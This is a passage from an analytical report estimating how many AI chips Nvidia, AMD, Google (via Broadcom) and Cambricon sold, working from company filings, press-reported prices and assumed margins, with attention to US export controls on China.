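Nvidia's totals for Hopper and Blackwell exclude China, where its main AI chip from early 2024 was the H20, a slower member of the Hopper generation. Nvidia has disclosed some H20 revenue but not how many of the chips it sold. An estimate based on its filings puts sales at about 1.35 million by April 2025, with a range of 1.1 to 1.65 million. American officials deciding what to let Nvidia export need this number to judge how much computing capacity legal sales have already added in China.

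### When Nvidia could sell the H20

In October 2023 the United States barred Nvidia from selling the A800 and H800 in China, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. The H20's AI performance is less than 15% of the H100's, according to TechNode (2024), but this figure understates its value for running trained models, which depends heavily on memory speed. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), an Institute for Progress study, calls the H20 best in class for running such models efficiently.

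H20 sales began around February 2024. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the chip. The government later offered to let sales resume in exchange for 15% of the revenue, but Fortune (2025) reported in August that no regulation yet required the payment. Adamson and colleagues report that Chinese regulators had banned purchases by October. Nearly all legal sales to China therefore fell within about 14 months. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said the H20 had no market outside China, so H20 revenue in those months is a good measure of Chinese purchases.

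### Where the figure of 1 million comes from

In early 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese distributors were charging $12,000 to $15,000 per H20. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* repeats the report and adds that a server with eight H20s cost 1.4 million yuan, or about $24,600 per chip, roughly twice the price of an H20 alone. The rest of a server costs about the same whichever chip it holds, so it raises the price per chip by a larger percentage when the chips are cheap. Adamson and colleagues found that an H20 server cost 13 times as much as one H20, compared with 10 times for the H200.

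The most widely cited count comes from Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* (February 2025), which reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 and earned over $12 billion from them. At the $12,000 price, 1 million chips would bring in $12 billion, so any two of these figures determine the third, and their agreement is not independent evidence for the count.

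All three may come from a single forecast. In July 2024 SemiAnalysis predicted that Nvidia would sell over 1 million H20s that year for more than $12 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* gives the accompanying price as $12,000 to $13,000 per chip, and Fortune (2024) and TechNode published the same totals. Reuters did not name its analysts, but their numbers match SemiAnalysis's. If Reuters was repeating the July forecast, its article is not evidence of what Nvidia sold in the second half of 2024.

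Epoch AI uses the Reuters article as one of three reports supporting its H20 price. In another, TechPowerUp gave a price of $12,000 in July 2024, the same month as the SemiAnalysis forecast, so the two may share a source. Only the distributors' prices are clearly separate evidence, and they presumably include a markup that Nvidia never received. Epoch AI's range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 allows for some markup. Its range for 2025 is $10,000 to $13,000.

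### An estimate from Nvidia's filings

Nvidia's own accounts include revenue figures that do not depend on SemiAnalysis. The most useful is for the quarter that ended in April 2025, for which Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales, all made before the license requirement. Dividing by Epoch AI's central price for that year, $11,400, gives about 400,000 chips. Price is the only uncertain input, and Epoch AI's price range gives 350,000 to 460,000 chips.

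H20 revenue for fiscal 2025 has to be estimated from China's share of Nvidia's sales, which Epoch AI puts at about 13%. Nvidia's total revenue was roughly $130 billion, so about $17 billion came from China. Applying the 13% to data-center hardware alone, as in the worked year above, assumes that China bought the same share of every product line. Another approach is to subtract China's purchases of gaming GPUs, networking and everything else from the $17 billion.

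In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia billed $5.5 billion to China, of which about $0.9 billion was for products other than the H20. If those products also brought in $0.9 billion a quarter during fiscal 2025, the H20 brought in $13.3 billion that year. But they may have brought in more, because Nvidia billed $2.5 billion to China in the quarter to April 2024, when H20 shipments were only beginning. If other products averaged $1.75 billion a quarter, about midway between $0.9 billion and $2.5 billion, H20 revenue was $10 billion. Subtracting the full $2.5 billion every quarter would leave only $7 billion, which is probably too low, because some H20s had already shipped by April 2024.

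| H20 revenue in fiscal 2025 | Chips at $15,000 | Chips at $12,200 | Chips at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.0B | 0.67 million | 0.82 million | 1.00 million |
| $13.3B | 0.89 million | 1.09 million | 1.33 million |

Combining the two ranges with the rule for multiplied errors gives about 940,000 chips for fiscal 2025, with a range of 730,000 to 1.2 million. Adding the following quarter gives the total of 1.35 million. The price error, which both periods probably share, accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the total.

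The analysts' figure of 1 million chips for 2024 fits this estimate, but 800,000 would fit too. The filings support the analysts' revenue figure reasonably well, but they don't include a price per chip, so the count still relies on the same few press reports for the price.

At 15% of an H100 each, 1.35 million H20s amount to about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

### Chips that Nvidia made but could not ship

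After the license requirement, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and for supplies it had committed to buy. Companies record inventory at cost, so the charge has to be divided by the cost of making a chip rather than its selling price. If the H20 earned the 71.3% gross margin that Nvidia reported for the quarter excluding the charge, a chip selling for $11,400 cost about $3,300 to make, and $4.5 billion would cover nearly 1.4 million chips. This estimate is very rough because part of the charge was for materials that had not yet been made into chips.

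Nvidia's lost sales suggest that fewer H20s went to China. The company could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Together, these lost sales come to about 920,000 chips, or fewer if the two amounts overlap. Nvidia had therefore been preparing to supply about as many H20s in a few months as it had sold in all of fiscal 2025. An estimate based on TSMC's output could wrongly count these chips as exports to China.

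### Why revenue by country can mislead

In its filing for the April 2025 quarter, Nvidia assigns revenue to countries by the customer's billing address. It warns that "The end customer and shipping location may be different from our customer's billing location."

| Billing location | Quarter to April 2024 | Quarter to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $13.5B | $20.7B |
| Singapore | $4.0B | $9.0B |
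| Taiwan | $4.4B | $7.2B |
| China, including Hong Kong | $2.5B | $5.5B |
| Other | $1.6B | $1.6B |

Nvidia billed more revenue to Singapore than to China, but it says that customers centralize their invoicing in Singapore and that the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". It also says that American customers' orders made up over 99% of the revenue billed to Singapore for export-controlled data-center chips. Its examples of those chips do not include the H20, so customers could still have paid for H20s through Singapore and sent them to China. Server manufacturers in Taiwan could also have bought H20s for Chinese clients. If either happened on a large scale, subtracting other products from the revenue billed to China would give too low an H20 count.

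Sorting revenue by where customers are headquartered would solve only part of the problem. For example, chips that a Chinese company installed in Malaysia would count toward China's total even though they never entered China.

Sales of chips that are later smuggled into China would normally be billed to another country. Adamson and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If they were all H100s, as the study assumes, Nvidia received about $4 billion for them at Epoch AI's central price. They would have provided about as much computing capacity as all the H20s sold in fiscal 2025, so an analyst who looked only at sales billed to China would miss about half of the capacity that reached the country.

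### How a policy study used a revenue-based count

In October 2025 the US government was reportedly considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned single-die Blackwell chip with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. Adamson and colleagues estimated how the sales would change the computing capacity each country acquired in 2026.

The study projected Nvidia's Compute revenue for fiscal 2026 at $154.7 billion. It assumed that Nvidia sold four Blackwells for every H100, at an average Blackwell price of $45,796, which gave 2.97 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s. Together, these chips have the computing capacity of 2.31 million B300s. The study then added the chips already installed and assumed that the total would grow 2.3-fold during 2026. To include other American designers, it divided Nvidia's output by 0.63, the company's share of TSMC's advanced packaging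 capacity. This put American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s.

Three days after the study's publication, Huang disclosed the Blackwell count that implies revenue of only about $33,500 per chip. The table below repeats the study's calculation at lower prices, with its other assumptions unchanged. The last two columns show how many times as much capacity the United States would acquire as China.

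| Blackwell price | US production in 2026, in B300s | No exports or smuggling | China buys 26% of Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,796 | 6.89 million | 31 | 4.0 |
| $40,000 | 7.46 million | 34 | 4.0 |
| $33,500 | 8.34 million | 37 | 4.1 |

The lowest price raises production by 21%, but it barely changes the American advantage if exports go ahead, because both countries' purchases grow by the same proportion. The advantage changes more under a complete ban, because China would then have only its own chips, which the study estimates at the equivalent of 167,000 B300s regardless of Nvidia's price.

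The American advantage depends far more on the share of chips that China buys than on their price. In the study's scenarios, raising that share from 26% to 45% cuts the advantage from 4.0 to 2.4. A large error in price would therefore make the study's chip counts wrong but would not overturn its conclusion that exports would sharply reduce the American lead.

### H200 sales to China in 2026

President Trump later agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the government began reviewing license applications individually. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten companies but Beijing then restricted imports. On November 17 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China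 in the quarter to October 25 and was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excludes data-center revenue from China.

At $27,000 each, the price implied by the H200 orders mentioned earlier, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. The price may have been higher, because Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). If Nvidia passed on the whole tariff, the count falls to about 71,000.

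Using Chinese resale prices would give a much lower count. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university purchase in October at 437,350 yuan per card, or roughly $60,000. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by that price would give only 40,000 chips.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who say about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, far more than any of these counts. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may have recorded some of that revenue earlier, or may not have recorded it yet, and the reported number could also be wrong. In the 2025 filing, Nvidia counted Hong Kong as part of China. If it still does, its Chinese revenue could already include chips in a Hong Kong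 warehouse that no company on the mainland can use yet.

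## AMD and Google: when neither chip revenue nor price is reported

Nvidia reports its data-center revenue from computing products, so estimates of its chip shipments can start from a published figure. AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. Google mostly uses its AI chips, called TPUs, itself or rents them out, so its accounts don't show a similar figure for chip sales. Researchers must estimate chip revenue for both companies and then divide it by a price, which for Google they must also work out from production costs.

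### Separating AMD's AI chips from its server processors

AMD's AI chips are called Instinct GPUs, and its server processors are called EPYC CPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* separates the revenue from the two using two company statements. AMD said Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, said revenue from the MI300 series passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI filled in the other quarters by assuming that Instinct's share of data-center revenue rose steadily through 2024. It had no such statements for 2025 and used ranges instead.

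| Quarter | Data-center revenue | Assumed Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34B | 30% | $0.7B |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83B | 36% | $1.0B |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55B | 42% | $1.5B |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86B | 47% | $1.8B |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67B | 35% to 45% | $1.3B to $1.7B |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24B | 25% to 40% | $0.8B to $1.3B |
| Q3 2025 | $4.34B | 40% to 53% | $1.7B to $2.3B |

The 2024 figures add up to $5.0 billion, or 40% of that year's data-center revenue. Epoch AI's own annual summary gives 44%, which would be $5.5 billion and mean 10% more chips. Both are consistent with AMD's statement, because "exceeded $5 billion" gives only a minimum.

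The two statements constrain annual revenue much more tightly than they constrain quarterly revenue. If Instinct brought in $0.4 billion in the first quarter of 2024 and $2.1 billion in the fourth, the year would still total $5.0 billion, but the estimate for the fourth quarter would be 17% higher.

In 2025 Instinct's share fell and then recovered. New export controls in April stopped AMD from selling the MI308, its chip for China, and demand for another new model, the MI325X, was weak. The MI350 series raised sales in the third quarter. AMD's accounts confirm parts of this. AMD (2026) lists $800 million of inventory and related charges for the MI308 in the second quarter of 2025, which, like Nvidia's H20 charge, are costs rather than lost revenue. AMD (2025) reports no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter.

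For the second quarter of 2025, the top of the assumed revenue range for AMD's AI chips is 1.6 times the bottom. For the price of the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip at the time, the top is 1.5 times the bottom. Under the rule for multiplied errors, these ranges give the shipment estimate an uncertainty of a factor of about 1.36 in either direction, compared with 1.22 if only the price were uncertain. An error in AI chips' share of data-center revenue has a larger effect when the share is small. An error of five percentage points changes the revenue estimate by 17% if the true share is 30%, but by 11% if it is 47%.

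### How many chips AMD sold in 2024

Epoch AI assumes the MI300X sold for $10,000 to $15,000. The low end matches a Citi estimate of what Microsoft paid. Dividing $5 billion by these prices gives a range of 333,000 to 500,000 chips.

Epoch AI's table of quarterly sales has about 480,000 AMD chips for the year, close to the top of that range, because nearly a third of them were cheaper models.

| Chip | Assumed price | Units in 2024 |
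|---|---|---|
| MI300X | $10,000 to $15,000 | 325,000 |
| MI300A | $6,000 to $7,500 | 110,000 |
| MI250X | $8,000 to $12,000 | 45,000 |

AMD designed the MI300A mainly for scientific computing. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, contains about 44,500 of them, and Epoch AI calculated the chip's price from the cost of that machine. El Capitan's chip count is also a rough check on the number sold. According to Epoch AI's documentation, AMD delivered most of El Capitan's chips in the second and third quarters of 2024, and sales then declined. But Epoch AI's table shows sales peaking in the fourth quarter, at 52,000, and a total for the year 2.5 times the number in El Capitan.

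Other buyers may have taken the rest. If they didn't, and the extra revenue came from the MI300X, AMD sold about 450,000 chips in 2024 instead of 480,000. That total is 6% lower, but it includes 361,000 MI300Xs, 11% more than first estimated.

TechInsights counted about 50,000 AMD data-center GPUs for 2023, which implies that sales grew almost tenfold in 2024. That growth is believable because AMD's first big AI product, the MI300X, launched in December 2023, but it doesn't help to choose between 333,000 and 500,000.

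Chip counts became a poorer guide to AMD's business in 2025. Between the first and third quarters, Epoch AI's estimate of AMD's shipments fell from 122,000 chips to 114,000, while the chips' combined computing capacity rose by 27%. The new MI350X cost nearly twice as much as the MI300X and was about 1.8 times as fast.

### AMD's disclosures in 2026

AMD still does not report Instinct and EPYC revenue separately. Its data-center segment, which includes both product lines according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026), had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $8.5 billion in the third. However, the company's comments do put limits on the AI portion.

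Growth rates set the first limit on Instinct revenue. In *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, Kovar (2026) reports that server sales to both cloud and enterprise customers more than doubled from a year earlier. Since the whole segment grew by 97%, Instinct revenue must have grown by less. If Instinct's share was between 40% and 53% in the third quarter of 2025, the rest of the segment brought in $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion. Doubling that leaves at most $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion for Instinct a year later.

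AMD also forecast that its data-center AI revenue would overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call. AI revenue in the third quarter was therefore presumably less than half of the $8.5 billion in data-center revenue, or below about $4.25 billion. For the fourth quarter, AMD expected total revenue of about $17 billion. If its other businesses stayed at $4.9 billion, data-center revenue would be about $12.1 billion, and AI would account for more than half of that, or over $6 billion.

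Converting $6 billion into a chip count requires a price for the MI455X, which AMD began shipping in volume in the third quarter. Customers are installing it in Helios racks, so AMD's revenue per chip may include other rack parts, as Nvidia's does for Blackwell. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, $6 billion is 200,000 chips, and at $45,000 it is about 133,000. AMD has also given some customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares and can act as a discount that a quoted chip price would not include.

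AMD describes its largest deals in gigawatts instead of chips. Anthropic, for example, agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI450-series GPUs. The previous flagship, the MI355X, draws 1,400 watts. If the new chips drew the same and the data center used twice as much power as its chips, 2 gigawatts would support about 710,000 chips. If the 2 gigawatts covered only the chips, it would support about 1.4 million. The MI450 chips may well draw more, which would lower both numbers.

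These commitments also span several years. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI expected its first Helios racks to come online in the fourth quarter of 2026 and deployments to accelerate throughout 2027. Adding up the announced gigawatts would greatly overstate what AMD shipped in 2026.

### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom turns that architecture into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom's revenue therefore includes Google's payments, so Epoch AI starts its estimate from that revenue.

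Broadcom's reported AI semiconductor revenue covers both networking products and custom chips. Its executives have said that custom chips bring in roughly 65% to 70% of the total.

| Step | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue | $12.2B | about $20B |
| Share from custom chips | 65% to 70% | about 65% |
| Custom chip revenue | $7.9B to $8.5B | about $13B |
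| Google's spending on TPUs | $7B to $7.5B | $11B to $13B |

To estimate Google's part of Broadcom's 2024 custom-chip revenue, Epoch AI treated Google and Meta as the two main customers and subtracted the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom. If Meta spent some of that on networking equipment, Google's part would be slightly larger.

Epoch AI estimated the 2025 figure in three ways. Analysts' estimates that Google accounted for about 90% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue imply about $12 billion. Other analysts put Google's spending directly at $11 billion to $13 billion. Epoch AI also assumed that TPU spending grew in line with Google's total capital spending, which rose roughly 75%, and got $12 billion to $13 billion. This last method is the weakest because capital spending also pays for buildings and other companies' chips, and because the result would mean that little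 or none of Broadcom's $13 billion in custom chip revenue came from Meta and other customers.

Even so, $11 billion to $13 billion is a range of about ±8%, much narrower than the range for AMD's 2025 revenue. Most of the uncertainty for Google comes from the price and the product mix.

Broadcom's fiscal 2025 ended on November 2, 2025, about two months before the calendar year did. Epoch AI spreads these figures across calendar quarters, as it does Nvidia's.

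### A price built from cost and margin

Since Google does not buy TPUs on an open market, Epoch AI estimates what each chip costs Broadcom and adds a profit margin. The production cost has four parts:

- the logic die, which depends on the price of a silicon wafer, the size of the die and the fraction of dies that work
- high-bandwidth memory, priced by the gigabyte
- advanced packaging, which joins the die and the memory
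- power delivery hardware, the circuit board, and final assembly and testing

Epoch AI leaves networking out of this cost because Broadcom counts it separately from custom chips.

As with Nvidia's B200, dividing the cost by one minus the gross margin gives the price. A chip that costs $5,000 to make, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for the TPU v7, would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. Broadcom does not publish its margin on TPUs, and the available evidence points to quite different prices:

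| Gross margin | Price of a $5,000 chip | Basis for the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | $9,100 | Low end of a suggestion that Broadcom's chief executive rejected in 2026 |
| 50% | $10,000 | Bottom of Epoch AI's range |
| 55% | $11,100 | Estimate by the bank UBS |
| 60% | $12,500 | Epoch AI's central assumption |
| 65% | $14,300 | Top of Epoch AI's range |
| 75% | $20,000 | Broadcom's company-wide margin in early 2024 |

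Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to those of the company as a whole. In 2025 Broadcom consistently said that their margins were lower than that, and hinted that they were also lower than those of its other semiconductors. In 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was only 45% to 50%, and said that AI products would be "fairly consistent" with the rest of the semiconductor business, which had a 68% margin that quarter. Executives have a reason to describe margins favorably to investors, so the lower half of Epoch AI's range seems at least as plausible as the upper half.

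The margin adds more uncertainty than the production cost. Epoch AI's cost range for the v7, $4,600 to $5,500, changes the price by about 9% either way, while the margin range changes it by about 20%. An error in the margin would also affect every TPU generation. If Broadcom's margin were 50% instead of the assumed 60%, all the estimated prices would be 25% too high and all the chip counts 20% too low.

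### Competing prices for the TPU v7

Epoch AI's median prices for three earlier TPUs are close to one semiconductor research firm's estimates: $2,700 versus the firm's $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 from both for the v5p, and $4,100 versus $4,000 for the v6e. For the v7, however, Epoch AI's median is $12,000 and the firm's estimate is $8,000. The Information also reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000.

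A price of $8,000 is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If the chip costs $5,000 to make, Broadcom's margin would be 37.5%, lower than any figure in the table above. At that cost, prices of $12,000 and $13,000 imply margins of 58% and 62%. The research firm listed the chip under an earlier name, v6p, so its estimate may predate the final design.

The disagreement hardly affects the total for 2025. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 v7s up to early November 2025, out of 2.35 million TPUs. Pricing them at $8,000 would add about 38,000 chips, or less than 2%. The price would matter more in 2026, when Epoch AI expected large-scale v7 production. $1 billion of v7s is 125,000 chips at $8,000 each and 77,000 at $13,000.

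### The January 2026 revision

Google does not say how many TPUs of each type it orders. Epoch AI estimates the mix from product announcements, industry reports and conversations with experts. It thinks TPU production usually switches quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia and AMD make old and new chips side by side for several quarters. The switch can also come well before launch. Broadcom was making the v5e in meaningful volume several months before Google announced its preview in August 2023.

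Epoch AI changed these assumptions on January 29, 2026, after feedback from experts. Its *Changelog* describes faster transitions between generations, with the v6e becoming the dominant TPU by the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI also lowered the top of its margin range for the years after fiscal 2023 from 70% to 65%. The estimated computing capacity of all TPUs rose by 36%, but the estimated number of chips rose by only 5.28% and their total cost by 2.73%.

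The next table shows why. It uses Epoch AI's median prices and its estimate of each chip's speed relative to an H100.

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips per $1B | H100-equivalents per $1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

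The v6e costs about 1.5 times as much as the v5e but is nearly five times as fast. Suppose Google spent $1 billion, half on each. It would get 307,000 chips with the capacity of 150,000 H100s. If it spent 80% on the v6e instead, the number of chips would fall by 12%, to 269,000, and the capacity would rise by 31%, to 196,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's actual revision raised the number of chips slightly, probably because it used lower margins. The midpoint of its margin range for the period after fiscal 2023 fell from 60% to 57.5%, which alone would lower the estimated prices by about 6% and raise the chip count by a similar amount. Epoch AI cut its margin estimates for fiscal 2023 by more.

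Assuming the wrong mix of chips can distort the unit count more than capacity. The count depends on the chips' prices, while capacity depends on how much computing power a dollar buys. A v7 costs nearly three times as much as a v6e but provides only slightly less capacity per dollar. Mistaking $1 billion of v7s for v6es would therefore nearly triple the estimated count but overstate capacity by only about 16%.

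The size of the revision raises doubts about Epoch AI's intervals. The current 90% interval for v6e units in the first quarter of 2025 extends about 30% above the median. A 36% revision to the capacity of all TPUs over several years would be surprising if the earlier intervals had properly allowed for errors in the mix.

The mix of TPU versions is also partly unclear. The documentation says that v5p production stayed fairly constant through fiscal 2025, but the January table shows it falling from 134,000 chips in the last quarter of 2024 to 32,000 in the second quarter of 2025, and then to zero. If Broadcom had still made 134,000 v5ps in the third quarter of 2025, and correspondingly fewer v6es, that quarter's TPU count would be 8% lower and its capacity 15% lower.

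Chip counts can be partly checked against component supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing the parts its counts would require with outside estimates of supply. This could reveal a large error across the industry, but a moderate error in the TPU count would be hard to see because Nvidia uses so many of the same parts.

### Selling TPUs to other companies

The Machine Behind AI's *chip design* puts Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue at $8.4 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, about double the figure a year earlier. If custom chips still made up 65% to 70% of that, and Google accounted for 78% of custom chip revenue, as the bank HSBC forecast for 2026, Google spent about $4.4 billion. That would buy 1.1 million v6es or 370,000 v7s. The two are much closer in H100-equivalents, at about 1.0 million and 860,000.

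Direct sales of TPUs to outside customers in 2026 make this calculation harder. Before then, an analyst could treat Google's payments to Broadcom as covering all TPUs, including those that customers such as Anthropic rented through Google's cloud. If a customer pays Broadcom directly, an estimate based on Google's 78% share of the revenue would miss that customer's TPUs.

If Google buys the chips and resells them, Broadcom's revenue still covers them, but Google will also report revenue from them. Adding a count based on Google's sales to one based on Broadcom's would count the chips twice. Google's resale price would also differ from Broadcom's price. Suppose Google bought v7s for $12,000 each and resold them for an illustrative $24,000. Dividing $1 billion of Google's sales by Broadcom's price would give about 83,000 chips, twice the true number.

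Resale would create a market price for TPUs, but that price would include Google's margin and perhaps the cost of the rest of a server or rack. It would therefore be an upper limit on what Google pays Broadcom, unless Google sold at a loss. Direct sales also mean that Google no longer owns every TPU produced, so estimates of its own computing capacity would have to subtract the chips it sold.

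## Cambricon: a chip company that publishes its unit sales

Beijing-based Cambricon publishes its revenue by product line and the number of chips it makes and sells, so analysts can check revenue-based estimates against the company's own count. For 2025, using the previous year's average price overestimates unit sales by about 26%, while using the market price reported that year underestimates them by 2% to 27%. This check is also uncertain because the published count combines data-center chips with much cheaper ones.

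### The published figures

The figures below come from two annual reports, 寒武纪's *2024年年度报告* (2025) and 寒武纪's *2025年年度报告* (2026) (寒武纪 is Cambricon's Chinese name).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 25,042 | 127,673 |
| Units sold | 38,941 | 117,436 |
| Units in stock at year-end | 851,666 | 857,057 |
| Cloud revenue (yuan) | 1,166.3M | 6,476.9M |
| Edge revenue (yuan) | 6.5M | 3.4M |
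| Other revenue (yuan) | 1.6M | 16.9M |

Cloud products go into data centers, while edge products are small chips for equipment near where data is collected, such as in factories and shops. Epoch AI attributes essentially all of Cambricon's AI chip revenue since 2024 to one cloud chip, the Siyuan 590. Cambricon's 2025 report names several older Siyuan chips but not the 590, so that attribution depends on outside analysts.

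The unit figures cover a single category, "smart chips and boards". Cambricon's share-sale prospectus, *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2025), defines this category as cloud or edge chips and the boards that carry them. Working out the number of Siyuan 590s therefore requires removing the edge chips first.

### Removing the edge chips

Epoch AI first assumes that all 25,042 units Cambricon produced in 2024 were Siyuan 590s and that the company sold every one. It assigns the remaining 13,900 or so units sold that year to edge products. Dividing 2024 edge revenue by 13,900 gives about 471 yuan per chip. At that price, 2025 edge revenue corresponds to about 7,200 chips. Subtracting those from the 2025 total of 117,436 leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

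Dividing cloud revenue by these counts gives an average price of about 46,600 yuan in 2024 and 58,800 yuan in 2025, a rise of 26%. Epoch AI's dollar prices, $6,380 and $8,510, show a larger rise of 33% because Epoch AI converts the two years at different exchange rates.

The average 2025 price depends little on Epoch AI's estimate of edge-chip sales. It would be 55,200 yuan if Cambricon had sold no edge chips that year, and 62,900 yuan if it had sold twice as many as Epoch AI estimates.

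### Estimating 2025 without the unit count

An outsider who knew only the cloud revenue would have had to assume a price to estimate unit sales. The obvious choices were the previous year's average and the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan that Epoch AI cites from reporting in September 2025.

| Price used | Estimated chips | Error against 110,232 |
|---|---|---|
| 46,600 yuan (2024 average) | 139,000 | +26% |
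| 60,000 yuan (low market price) | 108,000 | −2% |
| 80,000 yuan (high market price) | 81,000 | −27% |

Even the lowest price in the market range gives slightly too few chips. An analyst would probably have used a price near the middle, such as 70,000 yuan, which gives an estimate of about 92,500 chips, 16% too low.

Epoch AI attributes the low 2024 price to a discount. One customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of Cambricon's revenue that year and was the first large buyer of an unproven chip, so it could negotiate a low price. In 2025 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, which left Chinese companies with fewer alternatives, and Cambricon found more buyers. Four of its five largest customers that year were new, and the fifth, a long-standing partner, accounted for 19% of revenue. Epoch AI suggests that large customers still got volume discounts, which would put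 the average price at or below the bottom of the market range.

The evidence for the 2024 discount is weak. Reports put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 chips. If ByteDance was the largest customer, it paid about 46,500 yuan per chip, almost the same as the roughly 46,900 yuan per chip that other buyers paid for the remaining 5,000. But the 20,000 figure is rounded, and a small change in it changes the result considerably. If ByteDance bought 21,000 chips, it paid 44,300 yuan each and the others paid 58,600.

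Scarcity after the H20 ban can't explain the whole of 2025 either. Cambricon's cloud revenue was 1.11 billion yuan in the first quarter, before the ban, which is nearly as much as in all of 2024. If it sold those chips at the 2024 price, it sold about 23,800, and the average price for the rest of the year was 62,100 yuan. That would fit the market price reported in September. It would also mean that Epoch AI's quarterly figures are wrong. Epoch AI divides the year's chips in proportion to revenue, which gives only about 18,900 for the first quarter, and it acknowledges that this method understates early sales if prices rose during the year.

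Tax may explain why the estimate based on market prices missed. Cambricon lists value-added tax rates of up to 13%, and its sales revenue excludes this tax. If the reported market prices included 13% tax, the pre-tax range was 53,100 to 70,800 yuan. Dividing revenue by those prices gives 91,000 to 122,000 chips, a range that includes the unit sales Cambricon published. Epoch AI's account doesn't make clear whether the prices included tax.

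### How many of the 2024 chips were Siyuan 590s

The 26% error depends on the 2024 price, which in turn depends on Epoch AI's assumption that the number of units produced in 2024 equals the number of Siyuan 590s sold. Cambricon's reports give reasons to doubt both that production equaled sales and that all the units were Siyuan 590s.

The production figures cover every kind of chip and board, not only the 590. The growth rates in the 2024 report imply that Cambricon made about 225,600 units in 2023 but sold only 25,800. Its cloud revenue that year was about 91 million yuan, so most of those units must have been cheap chips. An analyst who used 2023 production as a count of AI accelerators sold would have overestimated sales by a factor of at least 8.7.

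Cambricon also sold some units from stock. In 2024 it sold 13,900 more units than it made, and it began the year with about 871,000 on hand. The finished goods it held at the end of 2024 had cost 255 million yuan, or about 300 yuan per unit, and it had written off 86% of that value. By Epoch AI's figures, a Siyuan 590 cost about 20,200 yuan to make, so only a tiny part of the stock can have been 590s. This supports Epoch AI's view that the extra units sold were mostly edge chips.

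Dividing the cost of sales of Cambricon's edge products by the same 300 yuan gives another estimate of the number of edge chips, without assuming anything about production. That cost was 3.17 million yuan in 2024, which implies about 10,600 chips. That would leave 28,400 Siyuan 590s, more than Cambricon produced that year, so the difference would have come from stock. But if the edge chips cost less than the average item in the warehouse, there were more of them, and the number of 590s falls back toward Epoch AI's figure.

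An error in the other direction is also possible. Opening stock plus production minus sales should equal closing stock, but in 2024 the closing figure is about 5,400 units too low. Cambricon does not explain the gap. It may have scrapped the missing units, given them away as samples or kept them for its own testing. If they were Siyuan 590s from that year's production, it sold only about 19,600 of that model.

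The next table shows how each possibility changes the 2024 price and the 2025 chip count that an outsider would have estimated from it. All errors are measured against 110,232 chips, although the alternative baselines would also change that figure by 2% or 3%.

| Assumption about 2024 | Siyuan 590s sold | Price (yuan) | Estimate for 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edge chips among the units sold | 38,941 | 29,900 | 216,000 | +96% |
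| Edge chips cost 300 yuan each to make | 28,400 | 41,100 | 157,000 | +43% |
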